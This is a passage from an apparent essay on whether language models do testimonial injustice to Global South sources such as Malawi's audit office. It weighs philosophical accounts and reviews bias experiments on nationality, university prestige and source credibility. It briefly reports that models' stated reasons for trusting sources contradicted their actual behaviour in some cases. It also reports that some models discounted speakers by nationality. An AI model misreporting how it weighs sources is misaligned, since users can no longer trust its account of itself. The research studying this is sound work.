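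Khanna and Li call 27% of languages "Invisible Giants", meaning they are above the median in vitality but below it in digital presence. The name exaggerates, because a language can be above the median without having millions of speakers. These languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, a pattern Khanna and Li see as a legacy of colonial rule. These regions are also generally poorer, so the pattern alone does not separate the effects of colonial policy from those of low income today.

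Language can explain only part of the gap between countries, because models did much worse on Nigeria than on Britain even when Afolabi and colleagues asked every question in English.

### Where this view and the scarcity view part

Much of this view is compatible with the claim that records are missing. If nobody asked the auditors, or a lender kept its review from the districts, there is less text. A model trained on the text that exists would behave the same whether prejudice, carelessness or poverty caused the shortage. The disagreement is then about history and blame, and evidence about the model cannot settle it.

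Misfitting concepts could affect the model's behaviour, but they do not explain the gap on official statistics. The questions from Moayeri and colleagues had correct answers as worded, and models still did worse on poorer countries. Misfitting concepts could instead produce a gap that such tests would not detect. A model that gave Malawi's official unemployment rate exactly would get full marks, even if the rate was of little use for understanding people who live mainly off their own fields.

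The best way to test for such a gap would be to reword a question. A researcher could ask who owns a field under customary tenure in Malawi, and then separately who may farm it, graze it and inherit it. If the model did badly on both versions, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it did badly only on the first, it had the knowledge, but the word "owns" had kept it out of the answer. None of these studies made that comparison. Even if the result were clear, defenders of the scarcity view could reply that pages about titles far outnumber pages about grazing rights, so a model will talk about titles unless the question directs it to something else.

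The view explains non-answers less well. In the land example, the danger is that the model gives a fluent answer. Mollema counts one refusal as erasure, in which DeepSeek declined to say who the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei is, but political restriction is a simpler explanation.

Safety software offers a more promising explanation. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that remove undesirable text before training and three guardrails, programs that block undesirable output when a model is in use. They ran them on sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The systems flagged sentences about some groups far too often, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans. Filters can therefore remove text about a group before training, and guardrails can block answers about the same group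 afterwards.

In that way, an institution's choices could lead to non-answers without anyone having judged a source. But these sentences mentioned groups of people, and a filter that wrongly flags a sentence about migrants because it contains the word "Honduran" may not flag a question about who audits public contracts in Honduras.

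## Whether a system without a mind can do testimonial injustice

Suppose Malawi's National Audit Office reports that a ministry broke the procurement rules, and a foreign consultancy reports that it followed them. A chatbot retrieves both reports and tells an official in Lilongwe that the ministry complied. The audit office has the better record on such questions, and the chatbot would have accepted its finding if the report had carried a Danish letterhead. The chatbot has relied on the auditors less than they deserve. On the prejudice view, that is a testimonial injustice. On the institutional view, the people and organisations around the chatbot are responsible for the injustice, because software cannot wrong anyone. Which view is right depends on what a hearer must be like to commit a testimonial injustice.

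### What Fricker asks of a hearer

As McWilliams explains, Fricker holds that a hearer who commits a testimonial injustice is normally at fault in two ways. The epistemic fault is forming or keeping a judgement without proper regard to the evidence. The ethical fault is the bad feeling, such as contempt, that makes the hearer resist the evidence.

Fricker requires an ethical fault because, she argues, a mistake can insult a speaker as a knower only if there is something ethically bad in the judgement behind it. The ethicist who took a colleague for a medic was careless, but she did not insult him. Fricker admits that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.

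Her further reason, which Maitra (2010) sets out and disputes in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, is that testimonial injustice would be too easy to commit if innocent errors counted. Fricker imagines three hearers who rely on generalisations that are usually accurate. One disbelieves a very shy man because he avoids her eyes and pauses as if making up a story. Another doubts a used-car salesman who happens to be honest. The last ignores a habitual liar who is telling the truth when he shouts that the house is on fire. Nobody would blame the last hearer, and Fricker thinks the other two made the same kind of innocent error.

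By this standard, a language model is an innocent hearer. There is no good evidence that it feels contempt for Malawians or anyone else, so it lacks the ethical fault.

Resistance to counter-evidence is harder to rule out. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so nothing one user shows it will change its answers to others. This is no sign of prejudice, because it applies to everything the model has learned, including the capital of France. Selective resistance would be stronger evidence of prejudice. A researcher could test for it by showing the model a record in which the Malawian audit office had been right in 19 of 20 past disputes, and then the same record for a Danish office. If the record led the model to rely more on the Danish office but not on the Malawian one, the model would be treating evidence much as a prejudiced person does.

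That might satisfy some accounts of prejudice. Boncompagni argues that Fricker never fully explains how a prejudice stops a speaker's words from counting as evidence, and proposes that it works like a hinge, roughly a commitment that people hold fixed while they test other beliefs. A model could have something like a hinge without having feelings, though Fricker's own definition would still exclude it.

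### Maitra's cases

Maitra thinks the definition is too broad in one way and too narrow in two others. It is too broad because hearers do not owe every speaker a fair hearing. In Maitra's example, Zara has far more news than she has time to read. She deletes an article as soon as its author mentions belonging to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that she knows little about and dislikes. The author is trustworthy on the subject. Zara has a prejudice and misjudges his credibility, but Maitra doubts that she wrongs him.

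The jurors at Tom Robinson's trial wronged him because they had taken on a duty to weigh each witness's evidence. They would have wronged him even if they had stopped listening out of laziness. Maitra allows that whether a hearer wrongs a speaker may instead depend on how much the speaker has at stake.

A chatbot that has fifty search results and can use only five is in Zara's position. It has never undertaken to treat anyone fairly, but the people who use and sell it may have. An official whose job is to act on audit reports has a duty to read them fairly, and still has that duty when a chatbot does the reading. A company that sells its model to governments as a policy adviser has arguably taken on a similar duty.

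Maitra argues that the definition is too narrow, because a speaker can suffer the same wrong when the hearer has no identity prejudice. Simon owns a business in a segregated world where black people get very little schooling. Arthur, who is black, has taught himself accounting and applies for a job. Simon does not believe that Arthur can do the work, because few black people in that world can, and he refuses to give him even a trial. Simon's generalisation is accurate, and he would give it up if the facts changed. But Arthur, like Robinson and Marge Sherwood, loses the power to make others believe what he knows, and the same will happen with the next employer.

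This case is the closest to a language model's situation. Suppose that audit offices in poor countries do make more errors on average, because they have fewer staff. A model could learn this from accurate text and then discount the one excellent office. Fricker would call that bad luck, but Maitra would ask what else the hearer could have done. In another case, a police officer dismisses a rape victim because she seems shifty, and he wrongs her by making no further effort to find out whether she is lying. A chatbot with a search tool could often look up the audit office's record, so whoever designed it to rely on the letterhead alone has less excuse than a hearer with only seconds to decide.

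Fricker could answer that the people who denied black children an education are the ones who wronged Arthur. That seems right, but it does not explain why Simon should feel free to refuse him a trial.

Maitra's other complaint is that a person can be prejudiced without resisting evidence. In Maitra's example, David thinks black people are lazy because the few he knows are out of work. He would change his mind if he met his other black neighbours, but he avoids them because he dislikes black people. A developer who left African government websites out of a training collection for a similar reason would be prejudiced in the same way, but not one who left them out because the files were hard to read.

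### When the evidence itself is unfair

In a sense, all of a model's evidence was selected by other people. If prejudice shaped that evidence, a hearer could weigh it perfectly and still be unfair. McWilliams reports two arguments that place the fault in the society that supplied the evidence. Sanford Goldberg holds that a hearer can wrong a speaker by doubting her, even reasonably, if racism or sexism has distorted the evidence and the hearer cannot tell. Endre Begby observes that an early belief controls how people assess later evidence, so a prejudice can sustain itself through rational steps.

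This would allow a charge of testimonial injustice against a model's answers without attributing feelings to the model. Fricker resists this. McWilliams quotes her later view that a purely structural testimonial injustice would have to be pre-emptive, because once somebody speaks, a particular hearer receives their word with prejudice. The audit office in the example has spoken, so by Fricker's reasoning either someone received its report with prejudice or there was no testimonial injustice.

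Boult, who has written a book on epistemic blame, proposes a way to blame hearers even when their evidence is contaminated. *Boult on normative expectations and testimonial injustice* (Brown 2025) describes and questions this proposal. According to Boult, a hearer can be blameworthy for believing a speaker less than is rational, and also for expecting too little of the speaker. Expecting something of people here means holding them to it. A teacher who predicts that a pupil will fail can still expect the pupil to try. On this view, a hearer who holds Malawian auditors to a lower standard than Danish ones has gone wrong, whatever her evidence suggests about their accuracy.

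Brown asks whether Boult's account explains, in epistemic terms, when a hearer owes a speaker belief, and whether the wrong is specifically epistemic. Brown also worries that the account blames the wrong people. A Malawian official who has read donors' criticisms of her own government for twenty years may expect little of its auditors, and on Boult's account she seems to be at fault. A defender could reply that her expectations are too low but her history excuses her.

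Even if Boult's account is right, it doesn't apply to the model. A model can predict that a Malawian report will contain errors, but no one has shown that it does more than predict. Holding people to a standard seems to require the capacity to be let down by them, which a company's staff have. If it never occurs to the staff that an African audit office could correct their test questions, they expect too little of that office.

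*Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025) examines how hearers can be culpable for testimonial injustice when stereotypes often affect them without their noticing. One answer is that they are culpable for how they formed their habits of belief. The thesis argues that some hearers are blameless for that too, and concludes that the definition of testimonial injustice should allow for structural causes and degrees of culpability.

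For a model, the upstream habits are its developer's choices of text, tests and rewards. In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, Holroyd describes a position that fits developers well. It holds that people may not be to blame for having a hidden bias, but may be to blame for taking no precautions once they learn that they probably have one. Moayeri and colleagues published their evidence of larger errors for poorer countries in 2024, so no large developer can now claim not to know about the gap. That evidence does not show that models discount Global South sources, but it gives a careful developer reason to test whether they do.

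The precautions are less simple for a language model than for people. Employers can remove names from CVs, but removing the letterhead from an audit report would also remove a legitimate reason to trust it, which is that the constitution gives the audit office access to the accounts.

Developers might also have obligations without being at fault. Fricker (2016), in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, allows for "epistemic agent-regret", similar to what a careful driver feels after an unavoidable accident. A company in that position could reasonably be expected to correct the error, but the auditors could not accuse it of contempt.

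### What kind of wrong it would be

Philosophers disagree about what makes testimonial injustice wrong, and some of their answers apply more easily to a machine than others. Fricker's answer, in McWilliams's summary, is epistemic objectification, in which the hearer treats a person as a thing to gather information from, like a tree whose rings show its age, rather than as someone who can tell others what she knows.

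This argument is too broad when applied to a model, because a model handles every document as material to process, including those from Copenhagen and Washington. If that is the wrong, Danish auditors suffer it as much as Malawian ones do, and giving the Malawian auditors less credibility does not add to it.

Other accounts describe the wrong as a failure of recognition. People need others to treat them as knowers in order to think of themselves that way. Auditors might well lose confidence if ministries stopped reading their reports and asked a chatbot instead, but they would miss the ministries' recognition, not the chatbot's. *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* takes the related view that the prejudiced hearer wrongs the speaker by responding in a way he could not justify to her. A chatbot can generate a justification on request, but people can hold its developer, rather than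 the chatbot itself, to account for a bad one.

Gaile Pohlhaus's account, which McWilliams also describes, fits a language model better. On this view, Greenleaf treats Marge as a lesser version of himself, whose observations are useful only when they support what he already believes. A model that relied on the audit office's findings only after the World Bank had repeated them would show the same pattern, whatever was going on inside it.

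Alex Steers-McCrum gives the account that depends least on the hearer's mind, arguing that speaking for other people without their authority is a testimonial injustice even without prejudice or a credibility deficit. Chatbots do this constantly. A chatbot that tells an official what "Malawian auditors believe" takes the auditors' place in the conversation, even if it does so respectfully. But it does the same to Danish auditors, so this wrong cannot explain why answers about poorer countries are worse.

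### Four candidates for the hearer

| Candidate | Contact with the auditors' report | Could it have an identity prejudice? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Relies on it heavily or lightly | Not in Fricker's sense | Nobody can blame it |
| The developer | Keeps or discards it, and trains the model that uses it | Yes, through its staff | Hardly ever reads it |
| The official | Sees only the chatbot's answer | Yes | May not know that the report exists |
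| The whole chain | All of these | Only through its members or its rules | Every member may be innocent |

The model is the closest thing to a hearer of the report, but whether it is one depends partly on whether the report counts as testimony to it. Fricker counts writing as testimony, and the auditors clearly meant to tell their readers something. They didn't write the report to train software, but someone who overhears a conversation can still learn from it.

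It is hard to say who the hearer is when a language model uses a source. In pretraining, a true audit report and a ministry's false denial are both just text to predict, so nobody accepts or rejects the auditors' word. Training text therefore seems to be testimony to its original readers but not to anyone in the training process, unless a staff member reads it and judges whether to believe it. Filtering comes closer to a hearer's judgement, because somebody decides what counts as good text, but most filters ignore whether the author is honest. Retrieval comes closest, because the answer can depend on a particular speaker's claim.

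Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests how to talk about such cases. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. Some philosophers respond by changing the definition of testimony. Bell would rather keep it and treat the system as if it were a human speaker, for limited purposes such as working out when to rely on it. Extending this approach to listening, and treating the chatbot as if it were a hearer, lets us ask whether it gives the auditors as much credit as a fair person would. The approach does not extend to blaming the chatbot.

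The developer can be blamed, but rarely deals with any one source. If engineers set a quality threshold and the software discarded the audit report along with a billion other pages, the engineers formed no opinion of the auditors. The charge of testimonial injustice is much stronger when someone at the developer judged people like the auditors, for example when a manager rejected a list of African government websites because they thought the contents worthless.

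The official is a person and has a duty to the auditors, but she hears from them only through the chatbot. She cannot disbelieve a report she has never heard of. If the chatbot's answer mentions the report and she ignores it because she thinks Malawian auditors are incompetent, she commits an ordinary testimonial injustice, and it would be one even without the chatbot.

The remaining candidate is the whole chain. *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023) defends an approach of this kind for systems that governments use to check people's accounts of themselves. Such systems can make testimony unnecessary, reduce its weight or challenge its truth. The chatbot might do the same to the auditors' report by answering without it, giving it little weight, or warning that official Malawian sources are unreliable. According to the chapter, more virtuous individuals will not easily fix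 the problem in government systems, so governments need other remedies.

Examining the chain reveals harms that no single person intended. But if the chain counts as a hearer whenever its output is unfair, testimonial injustice no longer requires prejudice, and the prejudice view becomes the same as the institutional one. Anyone who wants to keep Fricker's definition has a better case against the developer, because its staff can hold prejudices and can change how the model treats sources.

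### Three facts to establish

Knowing who the hearer is does not show that an injustice happened. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022), in *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter*, argue that proving a single case requires establishing three facts:

- The hearer has an identity prejudice.
- The prejudice caused the credibility deficit.
- There was a credibility deficit at all.

They think nobody can establish any of these when the hearer is unaware of the prejudice. In a later summary, Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2024) say that their target is Fricker's narrower 2017 definition, which they read as covering only prejudice the hearer is unaware of. They think that definition would exclude even the jurors who convicted Tom Robinson.

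Their doubts about prejudice come from psychology. The best-known test of hidden bias measures how quickly people pair images or words for a social group with pleasant and unpleasant words. A person's score can change a lot within weeks. A review of 492 studies with 87,418 participants found no evidence that changing people's scores changed their behaviour. So even a high score would not show that prejudice caused a particular judgement.

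The deficit is no easier to establish, because there is no agreed standard for how much to believe a stranger. A cautious person may reasonably believe less than a trusting one, and the usual signs of honesty are unreliable. For example, liars keep more eye contact than people who tell the truth. When researchers showed videos of truthful and lying speakers to 509 people, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, only members of the US Secret Service did better than chance.

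Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez accept that patterns of bias can be detected. If someone repeatedly rates women's CVs below identical ones from men, the ratings are biased. But the pattern does not show that the women got too little credit, since the men may have got too much. A source swap has the same problem. If a model relies more on a paragraph with a Danish letterhead than on the same paragraph with a Malawian one, it might be overrating the Danish source rather than underrating the Malawian one.

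The best reply is that two of the three facts are much easier to establish for a model than for a person. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only the source's letterhead, to see directly whether the letterhead changes the answer. A juror cannot be tested this way, because a juror who heard the same testimony again from a witness of a different skin colour would remember the first hearing.

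If we know the sources' track records, we can also calculate how much credit each deserves. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about compliance, the audit office is right 90% of the time and the consultancy 70%, that their errors are independent, and that nothing else favours either answer. When they disagree, either the office is right and the consultancy wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or the reverse, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The office's answer therefore deserves 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, confidence. A model that gives it only 50% gives the auditors 29 percentage points too little credit, regardless of how it treats Danish sources.

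Real sources seldom have such clear records, and consultants often copy from auditors. Reaching 79% also wouldn't settle every question of fairness. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that some testimonial injustices remain possible even when a hearer's belief matches the evidence exactly.

Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez suggest understanding testimonial injustice in general as a tendency in how a prejudiced hearer behaves. A model can have the same tendency without being prejudiced, so prejudice would still have to be shown. They add that where there is strong evidence of a widespread pattern, such as doctors disregarding women's reports of pain, hospitals should act without waiting to prove what any doctor was thinking. Developers could likewise act on a proven discount of Global South sources without first settling whether the model is prejudiced.

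### Hummel's demand for evidence

In *Privilege Under Review*, an August article about AI in medicine, Hummel (2026) asks anyone who makes the charge for evidence both that the injustice is present and that it makes the system's effects undesirable overall.

On the first demand, Hummel points out that discounting what someone says may be a response to evidence. Airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but nobody wrongs them by ignoring their views on how to fly the plane. The philosopher David Coady adds that if injustice has left a group ignorant about some question, it may be better that people do not believe them about it. Malawi's statisticians could be in that position if they lack the money for surveys. A model would then be right to rely on better-funded estimates, and the complaint would be about the funding. Hummel also notes that doctors' tendency to defer to software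 is not a prejudice against patients.

The second demand follows because fairness to sources is one value among several. If a model gave an official more accurate answers by giving less weight to ministries' statements about their own conduct, then on Hummel's argument the gain in accuracy could outweigh an injustice to an honest ministry.

Hummel does accept one case as proven, that of NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. In a study that compared one of its scores with a standard questionnaire, the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Clinicians in effect have to use the software, so it overrides people who know better. Hummel calls this epistemic injustice based on the software's accuracy, without showing that anyone involved was prejudiced. This seems to conflict with Hummel's earlier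 insistence that prejudice must be shown to be the cause, and it suggests that an unfair pattern of errors may be enough for epistemic injustice.

Critics of AI could also reply that the wrong people are being asked for proof. Auditors don't know what developers filtered out, so requiring auditors to prove a credibility discount favours the developers, who keep the records. Hummel partly agrees, warning that arguments about what counts as evidence can exclude people.

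Hummel separates deciding what a problem is from solving it, and thinks a tool's accuracy matters at the second stage. A model may be very accurate about who holds registered titles in a Malawian village, but that accuracy can't settle whether titles are the right thing to ask about. That question belongs to the first stage, and ignoring the villagers when deciding it could be unjust even if every answer the model gave were correct.

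### Conditions for the charge

Someone who says that a language model's answer involves testimonial injustice should be able to show the following:

1. **A speaker.** Particular people said something relevant, or would have done if prejudice had not kept others from asking them. Missing text alone is not enough.
2. **A deficit.** The answer gave their word less weight than their record on that kind of question supports. Unequal treatment of two sources leaves open which of them the model misjudged.
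3. **Identity as the cause.** The weight changes when only the speaker's stated country or institution changes, and real differences in reliability do not account for it.
4. **A responsible hearer.** Some person or organisation owed the speaker a fair hearing, and its prejudice caused the deficit. On Maitra's wider account, dismissing the speaker without checking any further may be enough.
5. **A harm that matters.** The discount made the answer worse, or it wronged the speaker seriously enough to outweigh any gain in accuracy.

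## Whether models discount a source because of where it comes from

A source swap changes only the name attached to a text, so it can test whether a model gives a speaker too little weight and whether the speaker's stated identity is the cause, which are two of the conditions for testimonial injustice. If a model accepts a finding from a Danish audit office but rejects the same text from a Malawian one, neither the quality of the writing nor the difficulty of the question can explain the difference. Researchers have run such tests by varying speakers' nationalities, authors' universities and several kinds of publisher. Models do treat some names worse than others, though it is harder to tell what about a name causes this.

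### How a swap measures weight

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, give the clearest measure. They show a model two tables that disagree about one fact and ask which answer is right. With no sources named, the model gives answer A the probability *P*(A | *C*), where *C* stands for the pair of tables. The researchers then attribute table A to one source and table B to another, call this version *C′*, and ask again. The source preference is:

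*SP* = *P*(A | *C′*) − *P*(A | *C*)

A positive value means that naming the sources moved the model towards answer A.

Suppose one report says that a ministry broke the procurement rules and another says that it complied. With no names attached, the model gives the first report's answer a 50% probability. If the first report comes from Malawi's National Audit Office and the second from a consultancy, the probability is 45%, so *SP* is −5 points. If the first comes from a Danish audit office instead, the probability is 60%, so *SP* is +10. The source discount is the 15-point difference between the two offices, 10 points of which are a bonus for the Danish office.

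The unnamed version therefore helps to show whether the model underrates one office or overrates the other. It doesn't settle the matter, because 50% is only the model's starting point and may not be the confidence that either office's track record justifies. If the track records were those in the earlier example, which justified 79% confidence in the auditors, the model would be underrating both offices, and the Malawian one more.

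Schuster and colleagues took several precautions that a careful test of Malawian sources would also need. Their 7,440 pairs of tables described fictional people, buildings and events, so the models could not rely on stored knowledge. They showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour a table for its position. They also read the probabilities directly instead of asking the models which source was more credible. When they did ask, the reply contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 cases, so an official cannot reliably find out how a chatbot weighs Malawian reports by asking it.

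The name "National Audit Office of Malawi" shows that the source is Malawian, but it also identifies a body with little international prestige, few readers abroad and little presence in the training text. Even a well-measured drop in the weight a model gives the source could come from any of these. For the prejudice view to be correct, the drop must come from the country, or at least from beliefs about its people.

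### Speakers from China, France and the United States

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether an author's stated nationality changes how models judge the same text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 disputed topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the author, giving 192,000 ratings. One version named no author, while others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, or a language model.

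When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% whichever model had written the statements. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Across all topics, the largest drop was 6.2 percentage points, in DeepSeek, a Chinese model. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points could have been due to chance.

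The models' explanations suggest that they marked down statements that didn't fit the speaker's nationality, rather than simply giving Chinese speakers less credibility. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the speaker was American, on the ground that the statement did not fit the American system.

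Germani and Spitale also found that the penalty varied by topic. On healthcare it applied mainly to Americans, on the environment there was no penalty for Chinese speakers, and on the war in Gaza two of the models agreed slightly more when the speaker was Chinese. The researchers conclude that the models associate people with their government's position and agree with them less when they depart from it.

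Such an expectation differs from Fricker's central case because it doesn't involve a low opinion of anyone's competence or honesty. It could still harm auditors. An auditor general who reports that a ministry broke the law is contradicting her own government, so a model that expects Malawian officials to defend Malawi might treat her report as less credible. The experiment cannot show whether this happens because it included no low-income countries and measured agreement with opinions, whereas an audit report states facts that the auditors were in a position to find out.

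### University prestige and country

Three groups of researchers have had models rate papers as a journal referee would, keeping each paper the same and changing only the details about the author, including the author's university.

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models rate 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as it is). The models rated every paper first with no author details and then with an author from each of six universities. The table shows how naming each university changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

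| University | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (US) | +0.221* | +0.115* | +0.118* | +0.109* |
| Harvard (US) | +0.242* | +0.082 | +0.118* | +0.179* |
| London School of Economics (UK) | +0.145* | −0.012 | +0.055 | +0.070* |
| Cape Town (South Africa) | +0.052 | −0.061 | −0.045 | +0.030 |
| Nanyang (Singapore) | +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.045 | +0.070* |
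| Chulalongkorn (Thailand) | +0.030 | −0.148* | −0.082* | −0.015 |

All four models favoured MIT and Harvard, although Claude's bonus for Harvard is uncertain. Gemma marked down the three universities outside the US and UK (Cape Town, Nanyang and Chulalongkorn), though the evidence is weak for the first two. Claude also marked down Chulalongkorn, by about a third of the difference between its ratings of papers from the 25 top-ranked journals and papers from the next 25.

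GPT-4o mini rated papers attributed to Cape Town and Chulalongkorn no lower than papers by an anonymous author. They fell behind papers from MIT and Harvard only because the model gave those two a bonus, so by this measure the problem is a credibility excess for famous universities. An economist in Cape Town could still lose out to one at MIT or Harvard if a journal had room for only one of their papers.

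The pattern doesn't follow national income either. Gemma treated Singapore's Nanyang exactly as it treated Cape Town, although Singapore is richer than Britain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues picked the universities for the international standing of their economics programmes, and say they did not test the effect of location. All three of the famous universities are American or British and none of the others are, so the results cannot separate prestige from country.

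Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) come much closer to doing so in *Justice in Judgment*. They chose eight universities that rank high internationally and eight that rank lower. The higher-ranked group includes Peking and Tsinghua as well as MIT and Cambridge. The lower-ranked group has three African universities (Lagos in Nigeria, Gondar in Ethiopia and Midlands State in Zimbabwe), but also Rostock in Germany and two American universities, Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville. Nine models rated 252 machine-learning papers under every affiliation, with author names typical of each university's country.

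All nine models placed all eight stronger universities above all eight weaker ones. A Chinese address did not stop Peking and Tsinghua from beating Rostock and both of the lower-ranked American universities. The published win rates also allow a rough comparison of prestige with country. A university wins when a paper gets a higher rating under its name than under the name of a university in the other group. Averaged over the nine models, the results are:

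| Universities | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| The eight stronger ones | 13.1% |
| The three weaker ones in the US and Germany | 6.3% |
| The three weaker ones in Africa | 5.6% |

The gap between strong and weak universities is about ten times the gap between the weaker universities in rich countries and those in Africa. Savannah State had the fewest wins in five of the nine models. It is a historically black American university, so race may have played a part, but a discount on African countries cannot explain why it came last.

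Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a partial exception. In its ratings, Rostock won 11.5% of comparisons, while the African universities won about 6% each. In some reviews it gave a reason, writing for example that an affiliation with Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". It wrote much the same about Savannah State, which also won about 6%. Rostock may have a better academic reputation than the others, so the model may have been responding to differences in reputation among the weaker universities rather than to location.

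None of the stronger universities in the study is in a low-income country, so the results don't show whether a high reputation would protect a Malawian institution as it seems to protect Peking University.

A university's prestige can affect a model's judgment even when the country stays the same. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini review ten papers under the names of two elite American universities and two less prestigious ones nearby. The model recommended rejection half a percentage point more often when the affiliation was less prestigious, although its scores for the papers' quality hardly changed. This small effect came mainly from the biology papers.

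A model can also have a preference that its final answer doesn't show. In 94% of comparisons, Ministral 8B gave an accepted paper the same whole-number rating whether it was attributed to the stronger or the weaker university. Macharla Vasu and colleagues then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model had assigned to it. On this measure, the paper scored higher under the stronger university 69% of the time and under the weaker one 27% of the time. Such a preference would not change most answers, but it could decide between two reports that are almost equally convincing.

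### Fame, repetition and unfamiliar names

The universities were real, so a model's ratings could reflect anything it had learned about them. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by inventing their sources too: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. They tested 13 models from four developers. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second.

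This should help Malawi's audit office, which is a government body. Most of the models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or event it described, which would favour a Malawian paper on Malawian affairs. But the agencies belonged to fictional places, and the researchers based the newspapers' names on American ones. The models might treat an agency differently if they recognised its country as Malawi.

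All the models tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers, which would work against most Malawian sources. A careful daily paper in Blantyre cannot match the readership of a large American one, because far fewer people live in Malawi and a smaller share of them buy newspapers.

Repetition outweighed all of these preferences. When a government agency's table conflicted with two identical tables from two social media accounts, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. They were evidently responding to the repeated text rather than the number of sources. The models still preferred the agency's table when the names of both accounts appeared above a single table, but they switched again, by an average of 30 percentage points, when one account's table appeared twice.

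A search on Malawian procurement might return the auditors' report and four documents that all repeat one foreign estimate. A model could then favor the repeated estimate over the auditors' figure, even if it ranks government bodies above all other sources. The same would happen to a Danish auditors' report with similar search results. Such results are less likely for Denmark, though, if more of what people write about the country draws on Danish sources.

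Some sources do badly because the model has no information about them. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked Llama 3.3 to rate the credibility of several little-known websites. It rated gooddaytemple.com low because it "couldn't find any information" showing that the site was reputable. The rating happened to match the one from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites, but Eldifrawi and colleagues call the model's rating unreliable because it had no basis. The same model gave only a medium rating to witneygazette.com, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly, after wrongly inferring from the name that it was a local news site.

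It is sensible to be wary of a website that appeared last week, but much less sensible to distrust a Malawian district council because few web pages mention it. If a model did this, simply swapping Malawi for Denmark would not show whether scarce text or prejudice was the cause, since both would lower its trust in the Malawian source. A researcher could separate the two only by adding a Danish council that is just as obscure.

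Larger models may handle unfamiliar sources better. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit of nine models in which the larger ones tended not to rate sources they had little information about, while the smaller ones were more likely to make mistakes. Declining to rate a source is fairer than giving it a low rating, but it does not help the council if the model then relies on another source.

### When a discount matches a source's record

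Models are sometimes right to discount a source, and preferring well-known sources can improve their answers. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five models to judge the authority of websites and compared their judgements with PageRank, a score that rates a page higher when important pages link to it. The best model's rankings correlated with PageRank at about 0.75. The researchers then collected ten web documents, from both prominent and obscure sites, for each of 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Letting a model filter the documents by authority clearly improved the accuracy of the answers.

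Fame is a good guide on these questions, because the obscure sites include lifestyle blogs and the prominent ones include the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. But on Malawian procurement, an obscure site may belong to the audit office, the only body with a constitutional right to see the accounts. PageRank scores a site by the links it gets from other sites. If foreign journalists and scholars have never linked to the audit office's reports, its site will score low however accurate the reports are, and a model that follows such scores will neglect the reports too.

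Yao and colleagues also observed that models associate high authority with web addresses ending in ".gov", which belongs to the United States government. They do not report whether models associate the same authority with endings like ".gov.mw", which Malawi's ministries use.

The beliefs that lead a model to discount a source can be false. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 8,000 CVs for invented academics, and it gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to those at elite universities. In reality, tenure is more common at universities that do less research. The model had learned to associate prestige with success more strongly than the facts support, and for tenure it had the direction wrong.

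Models do seem to take account of evidence in a source's favour, even when the source is at a weaker university. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran something close to a test for selective resistance, in which a model sees the same good record for two different sources. They described an author as having either 100 publications at leading venues or none, at both a stronger and a weaker university. Selective resistance would have made the long record help less at the weaker university. Instead, averaged over the nine models, the author with 100 publications got the higher rating in about 26% of comparisons at each kind of university. The test used publication counts rather than records of accuracy, and weak universities rather than poor countries, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general failure to update on good evidence.

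Peer review also differs from the official's situation because a referee has the whole argument on the page and can check it, so the author's address should have almost no effect on the verdict. An official who reads that unemployment is 20% cannot check the figure and has to rely heavily on who produced it. It would therefore be reasonable to trust some statistical offices more than others if their track records differ. But this reliance on the source also means that an unfair discount on a figure could be much larger than any these peer-review experiments found.

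### A test with ministries and statistical offices

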